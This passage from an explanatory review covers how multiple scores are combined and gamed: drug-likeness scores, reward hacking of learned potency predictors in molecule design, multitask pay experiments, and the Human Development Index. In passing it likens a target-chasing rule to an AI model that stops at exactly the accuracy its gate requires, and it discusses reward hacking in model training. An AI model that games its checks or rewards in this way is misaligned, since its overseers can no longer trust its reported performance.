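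NIST's *Multiple responses*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards agency, works through Derringer and Suich's example of a rubber compound for tyre treads. Twenty experiments varied the amounts of three ingredients and measured abrasion resistance, stiffness, stretch and hardness. An equation fitted to each property then predicted the results of untried recipes. The recipe with the highest geometric mean had predicted desirabilities of 0.34, 1.0, 0.49 and 0.76, for a combined score of 0.596. Stiffness got the perfect score, but its equation fitted the experiments poorly, so NIST stresses that engineers should make and measure the winning compound before relying on the prediction.

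Drug designers still combine scores with a geometric mean. *Moldrug algorithm for an automated ligand binding site exploration* applies the Derringer–Suich formulas with a weighted geometric mean. GuacaMol, a set of benchmark tasks for molecule-designing programs, includes one based on the heart drug ranolazine. According to *De Novo Molecular Generation via Connection-aware Motif Mining* (2023), a molecule's score on this task is the geometric mean of four scores, for greasiness, polar surface area, number of fluorine atoms and similarity to ranolazine.

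### QED, a score for resemblance to approved drugs

The best-known score of this kind is QED, the quantitative estimate of drug-likeness. *Quantifying the chemical beauty of drugs* (Bickerton, Paolini and colleagues, 2012) proposed it as an alternative to pass-or-fail rules. Under the most famous of these rules, Lipinski's Rule of Five, a compound is likely to be poorly absorbed if it breaks two or more of four limits, such as a maximum molecular mass of 500. Chemists routinely use the rule as a filter, which treats a compound just inside the limits the same as one far inside them. Since Lipinski published the rule, new compounds have tended to become heavier and greasier while still complying with it on average. This resembles the assistant that stops at exactly the accuracy its gate requires. However, the timing alone doesn't show that the rule caused the change.

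To build QED, Bickerton and colleagues plotted the distribution of each of eight properties across 771 approved oral drugs. They fitted a smooth curve to each plot and rescaled the curve to peak at 1. A molecule's desirability on a property is the height of that property's curve at the molecule's value, so the values most common among approved drugs score highest. QED is the weighted geometric mean of the eight desirabilities.

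To choose the eight weights, they tried every combination of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which makes 5⁸ = 390,625 sets. For each set they calculated −Σ q log₂ q over the 771 drugs, where q is a drug's QED. They treated this sum as Shannon entropy, a measure of information, and averaged the 1,000 sets with the highest values. The table gives the resulting weights. Its last column gives the QED of a molecule with a desirability of 0.1 on that property and 1 on all the others.

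| Property | Weight | QED if only this property is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alerts (groups of atoms linked to toxicity or other problems) | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Molecular mass | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Rotatable bonds | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Hydrogen bond donors | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Aromatic rings | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Greasiness | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Polar surface area | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Hydrogen bond acceptors | 0.05 | 0.97 |

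A geometric mean barely penalizes a poor value for a property whose weight is near zero. For example, a molecule with a very poor polar surface area loses less than 4% of its score. Bickerton and colleagues suggest that the properties with the lowest weights are redundant because the others carry much of the same information. That may be true of existing drugs, but a program searching for high scores could find molecules where the usual correlation doesn't hold.

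The weighting formula is also not a true entropy, because the scores q are not probabilities that add up to 1. An entropy over 771 drugs can't exceed log₂ 771, about 9.6, but the formula gives 293 for the best set of weights. Each term −q log₂ q is largest when q is about 0.37, so the formula favours weights that bring the scores of approved drugs towards 0.37, without using any information about which properties make a drug succeed.

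Replacing QED's weights with equal ones changes the score by more than 0.15 for only 18 of the 771 existing drugs. But the weights can matter when a program uses QED to design new molecules. *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* set the weight on structural alerts to zero because the alerts dominated the score.

Bickerton and colleagues also compared QED with the opinions of 79 chemists at the drug company AstraZeneca, who said whether they would work on each of 17,117 compounds. The average QED was 0.67 for compounds they found attractive and 0.49 for those they rejected. Rejected compounds that they called too complex averaged only 0.34, so the other rejected compounds, most of which they called too simple, must have averaged about 0.58. QED therefore seems to detect excessive complexity better than excessive simplicity. An earlier study found correlations of only 0.5 to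 0.6 between individual chemists' ratings of drug-likeness, so drug-likeness is a less natural feature than molecular mass.

Drug-likeness also depends on the target protein. *QEX* fitted the same eight curves to compounds known to act on a particular protein or protein family, and this version was better than QED at screening for inhibitors of specific proteins.

A final score can include QED without itself being a product. *Optimizing interactions to protein binding sites by integrating docking-scoring strategies* took the ordinary average of QED and a binding score. The geometric mean within QED limits how far its eight properties can offset one another, but in this average a strong binding score can still make up for a poor QED.

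### Searching against a learned score

Scores for potency often come from machine learning models trained on past laboratory tests. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, tested whether searching for high scores exploits such models' errors. For each of three proteins, they split a set of test results in half and trained three models:

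- The optimisation model learned from the first half, and the search maximised its score.
- The model control learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

Each model was a random forest (a collection of decision trees), and a molecule's score was the share of trees that classed it as active. If the search was finding genuinely active molecules, the two control scores should have risen along with the optimisation score.

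The datasets in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) were small. There were 842 molecules for EGFR (a protein that several cancer drugs block), of which 40 were active; 842 for DRD2, of which 59 were active; and 667 for JAK2, of which 140 were active. Each EGFR model had about 20 of the 40 active molecules to learn from.

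Renz and colleagues ran three search methods ten times on each protein. Heidenreich reports in *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* that the optimisation score outpaced both control scores for every protein and method. The gap was larger for the data control, whose score sometimes stalled or fell while the optimisation score kept rising. Many high-scoring molecules also contained features that a medicinal chemist would reject, such as nitrogen–fluorine bonds.

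Langevin and colleagues reproduced the gap between optimisation and control scores but doubt that the search caused it. They kept a tenth of the molecules out of training, added close variants of them to get smoother estimates, and found that the models already scored these ordinary molecules differently. For EGFR, the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data control scores below 0.2. A search would therefore produce a gap even if it only picked ordinary molecules with high optimisation scores. During the searches, the control scores never fell below the range expected from these initial differences.

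They then built two cases in which the three models agreed on the held-out molecules. One used data on another protein, ALDH1, split so that each half contained similar molecules. The other used the JAK2 data with larger forests whose trees were less able to fit individual molecules. When the searches started from the held-out molecules, the three scores stayed close together.

On either explanation of the gap, the designer ends up with molecules whose scores are too high. Langevin and colleagues' explanation is a case of regressional Goodhart, because choosing the highest scores also selects for overestimates. It gives designers a useful check, which is to compare several models on held-out molecules before running any search. But agreement between the models is only weak evidence that they are accurate. All three used the same algorithm and the same description of each molecule, so they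 may share errors, as reward models in an ensemble often do. Even in the two cases where the scores agreed, one search method produced molecules that were plainly unsuitable as drugs, including some with long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds.

Renz and colleagues suggest stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. This requires holding back a large part of the data, which is a significant drawback when there are only 40 active molecules.

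Their paper also includes AddCarbon, a simple program that defeats several scores at once. It inserts one carbon atom at random into a known molecule. GuacaMol rates how well programs generate new molecules that resemble known ones. It scores whether the molecules are valid, distinct from one another and absent from the training data, and how closely they match known molecules on two statistical measures. The table compares AddCarbon with a program that copies known molecules and with a neural network called an LSTM. The last two columns combine the five scores that Heidenreich lists.

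| Program | Novelty | Average of five scores | Product of five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying known molecules | 0.000 | 0.785 | 0 |
| LSTM | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.79 |
| AddCarbon | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.85 |

Multiplying the scores gives the copying program 0, but AddCarbon scores higher than the LSTM under both rules. The novelty score only penalises exact copies, so adding one atom to a copied molecule gives it the maximum score. No aggregation rule can correct this, because none of AddCarbon's scores is low.

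### Restricting the search to reliable predictions

A scoring model is usually more accurate on molecules similar to those it was trained on. The DyRAMO method therefore gives a molecule no reward unless it is similar enough to the training data of every scoring model (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025, *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*).

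They measure similarity by comparing the small substructures in two molecules. The Tanimoto similarity is the number of substructures that both contain, divided by the number that at least one contains. If one molecule has 40, another has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. A molecule's reliability sᵢ for property i is its highest similarity to any molecule in that model's training data. If vᵢ is the desirability of the predicted property, wᵢ its weight and ρᵢ the required reliability, the reward is

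(v₁^w₁ × … × vₙ^wₙ)^(1 ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ)) if sᵢ ≥ ρᵢ for every i, and 0 otherwise.

This score is a weighted geometric mean behind a set of gates. It follows the principle that a score should err on the low side for unfamiliar options. The drawback is that an excellent molecule unlike anything in the training data also gets 0.

The reliability levels are hard to set in advance. The search can exploit bad predictions if they are too low, and there may be no molecule that passes every gate if they are too high. *Goal-conditioned GFlowNets for Controllable Multi-Objective Molecular Design* (2023) describes the same problem in another method, where a program given an impossible combination of properties as its target gets a reward of 0 for every molecule and ends up sampling at random.

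DyRAMO therefore runs the whole design process repeatedly with different reliability levels. It rates each run by multiplying the geometric mean of the reliability levels, each rescaled to between 0 and 1, by the average reward of the top 10% of molecules. With three properties and 80 possible levels for each, there are 512,000 combinations. DyRAMO tries 10 at random, then chooses 30 more using Bayesian optimisation, which predicts from earlier results which levels are worth trying next.

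This rating can favour levels that are too low, because less reliable predictions may be inflated. Suppose high levels with a rescaled mean of 0.8 produce an average reward of 0.4, for a rating of 0.32. Lower levels with a rescaled mean of 0.5 and an average reward of 0.7 would be rated 0.35, so DyRAMO would prefer them even if most of the extra reward came from prediction errors.

Yoshizawa and colleagues tested the method by designing candidate cancer drugs that block EGFR. They scored each molecule on blocking the protein, resisting breakdown in the body and crossing membranes, and the chosen reliability levels were 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43. Bayesian optimisation reached a rating of about 0.38, while random trials stayed between 0 and 0.2. The example molecules had a predicted potency (pIC₅₀) above 8, so a concentration below 10 nanomolar should halve the protein's activity. They also contained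 quinazoline, a structure typical of known EGFR drugs.

Without the reliability gates, the search also reached high predicted scores, but its molecules looked very different from known EGFR drugs. Yoshizawa and colleagues call this reward hacking. But low similarity to the training data shows only that the predictions are less trustworthy. The paper reports no laboratory tests of the new molecules from either search, so it doesn't show how many would work.

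The best evidence that the gated search can find real drugs is that it rediscovered known ones. Yoshizawa and colleagues removed approved EGFR drugs from the scoring models' training data, and DyRAMO still designed one of them, gefitinib. In another test, they removed 777 molecules that were similar across the three training sets, to make it harder to satisfy all the gates together. DyRAMO rediscovered some of these too, including several whose measured potency was about 7 to 8. These results are less impressive than designing a drug from nothing, because the gates require close relatives of a molecule to remain in the training data, and the program that proposes molecules was trained on 224,153 compounds from a public database, which may have included some of the rediscovered ones.

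The gates became harder to satisfy as the number of properties grew. In a version with 13 properties, Yoshizawa and colleagues allowed only levels of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, and most of the chosen levels were low. Similarity is also an imperfect guide to reliability, because a small change to a molecule sometimes alters its activity drastically, which chemists call an activity cliff. A molecule can therefore pass the gate even though its prediction is badly wrong.

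They chose a geometric mean so that the search would not neglect any property, though they suggest that weighted sums may also be promising. They didn't compare the geometric mean with a sum, so the experiment is evidence about the reliability gates and not about whether multiplying scores works better than adding them.

### Properties without a score

Control models and reliability gates can reveal errors in the scores but not the absence of a property, such as ease of synthesis, which many early scores omitted. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) points out that a high computed score is useless if chemists can't make the molecule. For a designer who needs only a few candidates, it suggests searching first without considering synthesis, then discarding the molecules that can't be made. If the best remaining molecules score worse than the discarded ones,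 the designer repeats the search with a simple estimate of synthetic difficulty included in the score.

*Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* optimises docking scores together with the result of AiZynthFinder, software that searches for a sequence of reactions to make a molecule. This adds synthesizability to the objective, but the result is still a proxy, since a route the software finds may fail in the laboratory.

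Laboratory tests are the most direct check on the predictions. *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023) reports that many molecules predicted to be active turn out to be inactive when chemists make and test them. It attributes this mostly to over-optimisation, which raises the predicted scores while the real scores stop improving or fall.

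A laboratory test of the scored properties can't show that they are the only ones that matter. The 13 properties in the larger DyRAMO experiment included solubility, effects on eight other proteins that a cancer drug might block by accident, and effects on hERG, a channel that helps control heart rhythm. A molecule could do well on all 13, both on the computer and in the laboratory, and still damage the liver.

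## Models and field experiments of people paid on several measures

Employers often have to reward work they can only partly measure. A school can count its pupils' correct answers on a test, for example, but it can't easily measure their curiosity. Economists study such cases with a principal-agent model, in which an employer (the principal) sets a pay rule and a worker (the agent) then decides how to work. The pay rule corresponds to the combined score, and the target is the value of the work.

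### How pay for one task draws effort from another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) applied this model to jobs with several tasks. One of its examples is a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to drill pupils in basic skills at the expense of creative thinking.

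In the model, the employer offers a fixed sum plus α for each unit of measured performance. The worker then chooses her efforts on the two tasks, t₁ and t₂, so that the burden of a little more effort on either equals the extra pay it would bring. She gets some satisfaction from the job, so she does some work even when α is zero.

Suppose a teacher's cost of effort, in dollars, is ½(t₁² + t₂²) + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂), where t₁ is effort on basic skills and t₂ is effort on creative thinking. The middle term makes each task more tiring the more she does of the other, and the last term is her satisfaction. If only basic skills earn a bonus, she chooses t₁ and t₂ so that

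t₁ + ½t₂ − 6 = α and t₂ + ½t₁ − 6 = 0.

The solution is t₁ = 4 + 4α/3 and t₂ = 4 − 2α/3. Each extra dollar of bonus raises effort on basic skills by 1.33 units and lowers effort on creative thinking by 0.67 units.

| Bonus per unit of basic skills | Effort on basic skills | Effort on creative thinking | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| $1.50 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| $3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
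| $6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The supporters are right that total effort rises, but whether pupils benefit depends on how much they need both kinds of teaching. If the target is the product of the two, a small bonus helps and a large one does serious harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, unscored features fall straight to their minimum, but this teacher's own motivation keeps them teaching creative thinking until the bonus reaches $6.

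Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best bonus:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are how much a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which doing more of one task makes the other more tiring. The worker's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the variance of the error in measuring her performance.

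In the example, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is ½. If measurement is perfect and a unit of either kind of teaching is worth $4, the best bonus is 4 − ½ × 4 = $2. The bonus falls to zero if a unit of creative thinking is worth $8, and at $10 the formula gives −$1, a fine for good test results. Teachers could avoid the fine by letting the results slip, so in practice the best bonus would be zero. Noisy measurement lowers the bonus further, because a risk-averse worker wants compensation for pay that depends partly on luck. With rσ² = 4, the $2 bonus falls to $0.50.

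If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking, C₁₂ would be negative, and the best bonus would be higher than if the tasks were unrelated.

The case for a fixed wage is strongest when the worker cares only about her total effort, not how she divides it. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose punctuality is measurable but whose attention to detail is not. They assume that a job done without any attention to detail is worthless. If the contractor is willing to work 10 hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how she spends them, she follows the homeowner's wishes and gives some hours to each task. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would make her spend every hour on it, and the job would be worth nothing. A fixed fee is therefore the best pay rule among those that are linear in measured performance, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

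Complements make a partial score especially dangerous, as they do when features are omitted in general. The sudden switch is less realistic, since few people would abandon all care for a one-cent bonus.

Employers can also protect unmeasured work without changing what they pay for it. In the model, employers do better by giving the most easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A school could have different teachers for basic skills and creative thinking, if it can teach the two separately.

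Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees, who benefit from the long-term value of their restaurants, keep at least 90% of extra sales revenue. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This fits the prediction that strong incentives would lead these managers to neglect long-term value. But the pattern could have other causes, and it doesn't show how workers respond when their pay changes.

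### A bonus for quantity in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the pay of 126 workers at five factories in Fujian province, south-eastern China. The workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarms. Their managers recorded how much each person produced but inspected at most 5% of the items and did not record who had made them. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to check every item and trace each defect to a worker.

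After a baseline period, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24% above normal output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped, so every worker spent six to eight hours in each condition. In one session, the average bonus was about 40% of a day's base pay.

Output rose 25.6% above the baseline with the bonus and 9.4% with the encouraging letter alone. Hong and colleagues therefore attribute a 16.2% increase to the money. The defect rate was 72.4% higher with the bonus than with the letter.

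Almost all of this came from workers whose normal pay was a fixed hourly wage.

| Normal pay | Effect of bonus on output | Effect of bonus on defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Pay per item | +3.7% | No statistically significant increase |

In the journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also find a significant trade-off only for workers on a fixed wage. Their explanation in both versions is that workers already paid per item were close to their maximum speed, so a further bonus changed little. However, the researchers did not assign the two kinds of normal pay at random. Three factories used one and two used the other, so another difference between the factories may have contributed.

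Whether a 16.2% rise in output outweighs a 72.4% rise in the defect rate depends on how common defects were to begin with. If each item can have only one defect, the number of good items is the product output × (1 − defect rate). If 1% of items were defective at first, the bonus would raise the number of good items by about 15%. If 20% were defective, it would lower the number by about 5%. The break-even point is an initial defect rate of about 16%. A faulty alarm may also do more harm than an alarm that was never made, and Hong and colleagues did not study whether the bonus was profitable.

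Earlier studies had found weaker trade-offs or none. Hong and colleagues suggest that workers in many of them knew their employer could see the quality of their work, even if it didn't affect their pay. In one of the same factories, an earlier bonus for quantity had not reduced quality on tasks where managers could observe it. When a journal paid academic referees to submit reports on time, their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the article's authors became slightly shorter. An unpaid measure may therefore discourage neglect if people expect someone to look at it.

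The factory bonus was also brief, and the letters described it as short-term. Workers in a permanent scheme might take more care to protect their reputations, or find more shortcuts.

### Paying for success on both tasks

An employer who can measure both tasks still has to decide how to combine the measures. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, analyse jobs in which the employer needs both tasks done but the worker can easily substitute one for the other. They find that the best pay scheme makes the tasks complements for the worker too, by reserving large rewards for success at more than one task.

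For example, suppose a lecturer puts a share p of her effort into research and the rest into teaching. Her research succeeds with probability p and her teaching with probability 1 − p, independently of each other. If she receives $5,000 for each success, her average bonus is $5,000 however she divides her effort, so even a slight preference for research will lead her to abandon teaching.

Now suppose the university pays a single bonus J only if both succeed. Its average value is J × p(1 − p), which is highest at an equal split. If she would give up s dollars to do only research instead of only teaching, her best share of research is ½ + s/(2J), capped at 1. With s at $2,000, a joint bonus of $20,000 lowers that share to 55%, one of $4,000 lowers it only to 75%, and one of $2,000 or less has no effect. A product-like reward therefore produces balance only if it is large compared with the worker's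 preference for one task.

The drawback of the joint bonus is that it makes the lecturer's pay riskier. At an equal split, she earns $5,000 on average from either two separate bonuses of $5,000 each or one joint bonus of $20,000. But the standard deviation of her pay is about $3,500 with separate bonuses and $8,700 with the joint one, because the joint bonus pays nothing three times out of four. A risk-averse lecturer would want higher average pay to accept the joint bonus.

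MacDonald and Marx find that the best pay scheme typically doesn't reward every success with higher pay. If each task can only succeed or fail and two successes earn the most, a worker may earn less for one success than for none, because one success and one failure is what an employer would expect from someone who neglected a task. A product of scores is less severe, since it gives one success the same score as none.

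Some ordinary pay rules come close to rewarding joint success. Hong and colleagues mention a company that paid workers for each car windscreen they installed but made them replace faulty ones at their own expense, so working fast earned them little if the work was poor. The factory experiment paid workers only for quantity. It therefore supports the multitask model's prediction about partial measures but doesn't test whether joint rewards work better than separate ones.

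### Keeping the weights uncertain

Weights are hard to choose if the employer doesn't know which task a worker prefers. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a job with two kinds of worker. Each finds one task easier, and a unit of the other task costs λ times as much effort. The value of the work is

(δ × lower effort + higher effort) ÷ (δ + 1),

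where δ is at least 1. This is an ordinary average when δ = 1 and approaches the minimum rule as δ grows.

If λ is 1.2, a worker will do both tasks only if the one she finds harder pays exactly 20% more. But the other kind of worker finds that task easier, so when it also pays more, she will do only that task. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help, because each worker would pick the one that pays more for the task she finds easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of known, linear pay rules can get both kinds of worker to do both tasks.

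Their alternative is to decide at random, after the work is done, which task will pay more. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued similarly for unpredictable examinations in 1830, because candidates who don't know what will come up have to study everything. In a simple example, a coin toss decides which of two tasks pays $1 per unit of effort, and the other pays nothing. A worker who puts 10 units into one task gets either $10 or nothing. If she splits her effort equally, she gets $5 for certain. Both choices pay $5 on average, so a risk-averse worker prefers to split her effort.

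How well this works depends on how much the worker dislikes risk. In the table, λ is 1.2 and she is willing to bear the effort cost of 5 units on each task. The first column measures her attitude to risk by the smallest sure payment she would accept instead of an even chance of $10 or nothing. The other columns assume the form of risk aversion in Ederer and colleagues' model and ignore measurement error.

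| Sure payment she would accept | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task |
|---|---|---|
| $1.37 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| $4.38 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| $4.88 | 11.0 | 0 |

The reason is that risk aversion changes the aggregation rule. If x₁ and x₂ are the two possible payments and r is her aversion to risk, she values the gamble as much as a certain payment of

−(1/r) ln(½e^(−rx₁) + ½e^(−rx₂)).

Apart from a constant, this is the smooth minimum described earlier as a reward for designing molecules. The employer uses only sums, but the worker's fear of a bad draw makes her act as if her pay depended mainly on the lower score.

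Employers must pay workers more if the weights are uncertain, because workers want compensation for the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues show that some contract with known weights is better than random weights if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker is not risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or if the tasks are only weak complements. Random weights do best when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other, or when she strongly dislikes risk and measurement is accurate.

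The comparison also assumes that the employer can use only linear pay rules. If the employer could use any rule, a known, non-linear one could give the worker the same incentives at lower cost. The argument for random weights is therefore that they are easier to explain than a complicated formula. A designer who can use a smooth minimum directly has less need of random weights.

### Manheim's advice on choosing measures

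*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives practical advice on combining and hiding measures. The advice is based on reasoning and examples, not on an experiment comparing the methods.

He recommends diversifying the measures because any omitted subject has a weight of zero. If a school's rating is half reading and half arithmetic, science, art and physical education don't affect it. Even a crude measure of one of these, such as hours of art lessons, reduces the pressure to cut that subject. But more measures don't help if the same trick raises all of them. Adding tests in other subjects won't stop pupils from cheating on tests, and it takes time from lessons.

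Combining measures that require different behaviour can make gaming harder, because a trick that raises one may lower another. Manheim warns that the added complexity can hide loopholes from the designer and leave workers unsure what to aim for. A total can also conceal differences between groups. For example, one school district may do better than another for every group of pupils and still have a lower overall average, because a larger share of its pupils come from groups that tend to score low. Manheim therefore sees value in reporting the separate results too.

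Withholding a measure prevents people from aiming at it, as long as they understand the underlying goal. If they don't, the rewards seem arbitrary. People can also eventually work out the measure from who gets rewarded. Exams avoid much of this problem by using new questions each year, although pupils who know the usual types of question still have an advantage.

A compromise is to announce the measures but choose their weights after the work is done. Workers then know what might count, and an employer can give little weight to a measure that someone has gamed. Whoever chooses the weights could show favouritism, so Manheim suggests leaving the choice to someone with no direct involvement. Employers could also announce in advance that a random draw will set the weights. This makes favouritism harder, but random weights won't match the importance of each measure, and workers may find them unfair.

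Manheim also suggests setting a standard to reach instead of a number to maximise. A salesperson with a fixed bonus for reaching a target has less reason to harass customers once she has reached it. However, people can treat a limit as a target. He cites a safety rule capping airline crews' hours, which airlines treated as a level to aim for, so some crews may have worked longer than before. The last option is to stop measuring, which resembles the fixed wage in the multitask model.

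### Results that depend on human traits

The same basic trade-off can occur in a language model. The model doesn't get tired, but a limit on the length of its answers can force it to choose between careful reasoning and other things it is rewarded for.

The argument for a fixed wage depends more on human motivation, because it assumes that people do useful work without a bonus. In GRPO, a model learns nothing from equal rewards, so the closest equivalent is to leave its existing behaviour unchanged. This is sometimes the better choice, as it was for appropriateness in the medical experiment with ProRubric. But it helps only if the model has already learned the behaviour that the designer can't measure.

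Random weights encourage balance only when the agent is risk-averse, and standard reinforcement learning is risk-neutral because it maximises the average reward. If a coin toss decides whether accuracy or clarity counts, an answer's average reward is half its accuracy plus half its clarity. The model therefore has the same incentive as under an ordinary sum, but training is noisier. To encourage balance, the designer would have to put the smooth minimum into the reward itself.

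Joint rewards carry over to model training less easily than the theory suggests, because a model has to produce a successful answer by chance before it can learn from one. This is why the product of scores failed in Li and colleagues' experiment. A lecturer can read her contract and plan to succeed at both tasks before she has ever done so. However, the risk that makes joint bonuses expensive for employers doesn't affect a system that only maximises its average reward.

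Keeping a measure secret probably protects a training reward less well than it protects a pay scheme. Workers may see the results of a hidden measure once a year, but a model may receive thousands of rewards based on it, and training can exploit a pattern in those rewards even if the model is never told the rule. A hidden measure is more useful as the held-out check that Garrabrant suggests, though repeatedly choosing the model that scores best on it would make it another proxy being optimised.

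## Observation of composite measures in public use

Governments and companies use combined scores to rank countries, hospitals and social-media posts. Researchers can rarely assign different scoring rules at random in these settings, so they compare the results with something similar that the rule didn't affect, such as hospitals in a neighbouring country. Sometimes no suitable comparison exists.

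### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has ranked countries by its Human Development Index (HDI) since 1990. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), the index covers health, knowledge and standard of living. It uses life expectancy, two measures of schooling and national income per person:

health = (life expectancy − 20) ÷ 65

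education = (average years of adults' schooling ÷ 15 + years of schooling a child can expect ÷ 18) ÷ 2

income = ln(income per person ÷ 100) ÷ ln 750

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Before 2010, the Human Development Index (HDI) was an ordinary average of three scores. The UN Development Programme switched to the geometric mean so that a gain in income would no longer fully make up for an equal loss in health. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.70 from the average but 0.62 from the geometric mean.

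Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, objects that the new formula greatly reduces the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. The formulas above show how. For a country with income Y and life expectancy L, a small gain in life expectancy raises the HDI as much as extra income at a rate, in dollars per year of life, of

Y × ln(Y ÷ 100) ÷ (L − 20).

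If the same scores are averaged, the rate is Y × ln 750 ÷ 65, or about 10% of income in every country. The table compares the two rules for three invented countries.

| Income per person | Life expectancy | Value of a year of life under an average | Value under the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 47 | $20 | $5 |
| $1,000 | 55 | $102 | $66 |
| $50,000 | 82 | $5,092 | $5,012 |

Under either rule, a year of life expectancy is worth more income in rich countries, because the income score is logarithmic. But the geometric mean cuts that value by three quarters in the poorest country and by only 2% in the richest. In the poorest country, income growth of less than 3% would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy in the composite score.

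A geometric mean gives extra weight to the lowest score. The poorest country scores 0.42 for health and only 0.10 for income, so getting richer would raise its index value the most.

Those two scores depend heavily on where UNDP puts the zeros. If the zero for income were $190 instead of $100, a year of life in the poorest country would be worth $0.38 under the geometric mean, down from $5. Under the average, the same change would lower it only from $20 to $18. If the zero for health were a life expectancy of 40 instead of 20, the value under the geometric mean would rise to about $20. Multiplying scores requires a zero that means worthless, and it is hard to say at what income or life expectancy a country's development becomes worthless. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, attributes the lower value of longevity in poor countries to the geometric mean,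 not to the new bounds that UNDP introduced with it, though different bounds would reduce the effect.

He also objects that the index values extra schooling at many times its economic return. If adults in the country with an income of $1,000 average 4 years of schooling and children can expect 8, adding a year to both figures raises the HDI as much as increasing income by nearly half. An arithmetic mean of the three scores gives almost the same result, so the high value in this example comes from how the index scales schooling, not from the geometric mean.

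Francisco Rodríguez, who worked on the 2010 report, defended the index in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010), published on the website of New York University's Development Research Institute. He argues that the trade-offs are not values that anyone places on life, because the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people can do and be. In his view, the large dollar figures for rich countries show only that extra income adds very little to capabilities there, and societies also care about other things.

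Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, finds Rodríguez's position inconsistent, because Rodríguez also agrees that the old index was flawed in assuming constant trade-offs. Ravallion seems right, because if bad trade-offs are a reason to replace one formula, they also matter for judging the next one. A government trying to raise its HDI would follow the index's trade-offs whether or not they represent anyone's values.

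Rodríguez's figures suggest that the change of formula had a modest effect on the region critics worried about most. In the 2010 report, sub-Saharan Africa's average HDI was 0.389, or 62.3% of the world average. With the old formula, the share would have been 64.1%.

Ravallion prefers a type of index proposed by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which applies diminishing returns to each score before adding them. For example, averaging the square roots of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and then squaring the average gives 0.66, which is between the results of the two UNDP rules. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices imply more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings of countries. It traces each fault to a particular axiom and shows how to build an index that has neither fault. A designer who checks only the trade-offs or only the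 rankings could therefore miss a serious problem.

The HDI also doesn't measure inequality within a country. If half the children can expect 16 years of schooling and the rest none, the average is the same as if everyone could expect 8. Multiplying national averages can't show the difference, so UNDP publishes a separate version that adjusts each score for inequality.

None of this shows that governments game the index. Ravallion notes that UNDP has documented many examples of the index influencing policymakers, but a government gains little directly from a higher score, so it is under much less pressure to raise it than a model in training or a worker whose bonus depends on a score.

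### Star ratings for English hospitals

In the early 2000s, the government rated each National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust in England from zero to three stars. A trust that badly missed a few key targets, mostly for waiting times, got no stars however well it did on the other indicators, and its managers could lose their jobs.

In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) describe the governance of English public health care in the 2000s as combining targets with "an element of terror". They compare it to the Soviet regime, which succeeded at first and then collapsed. They argue that such a system assumes that the measured part of care can stand for the whole and that problems of measurement and gaming don't matter.

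Wales is a useful comparison for England because it had a similar health service but no star ratings. LSE's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services* (2014) describes the UK's four health services as very similar except in how governments ran them. LSE reports in another account of the research that by 2002 hospital waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales. A cause that affected both countries equally, such as better surgical techniques, could not have produced opposite trends.

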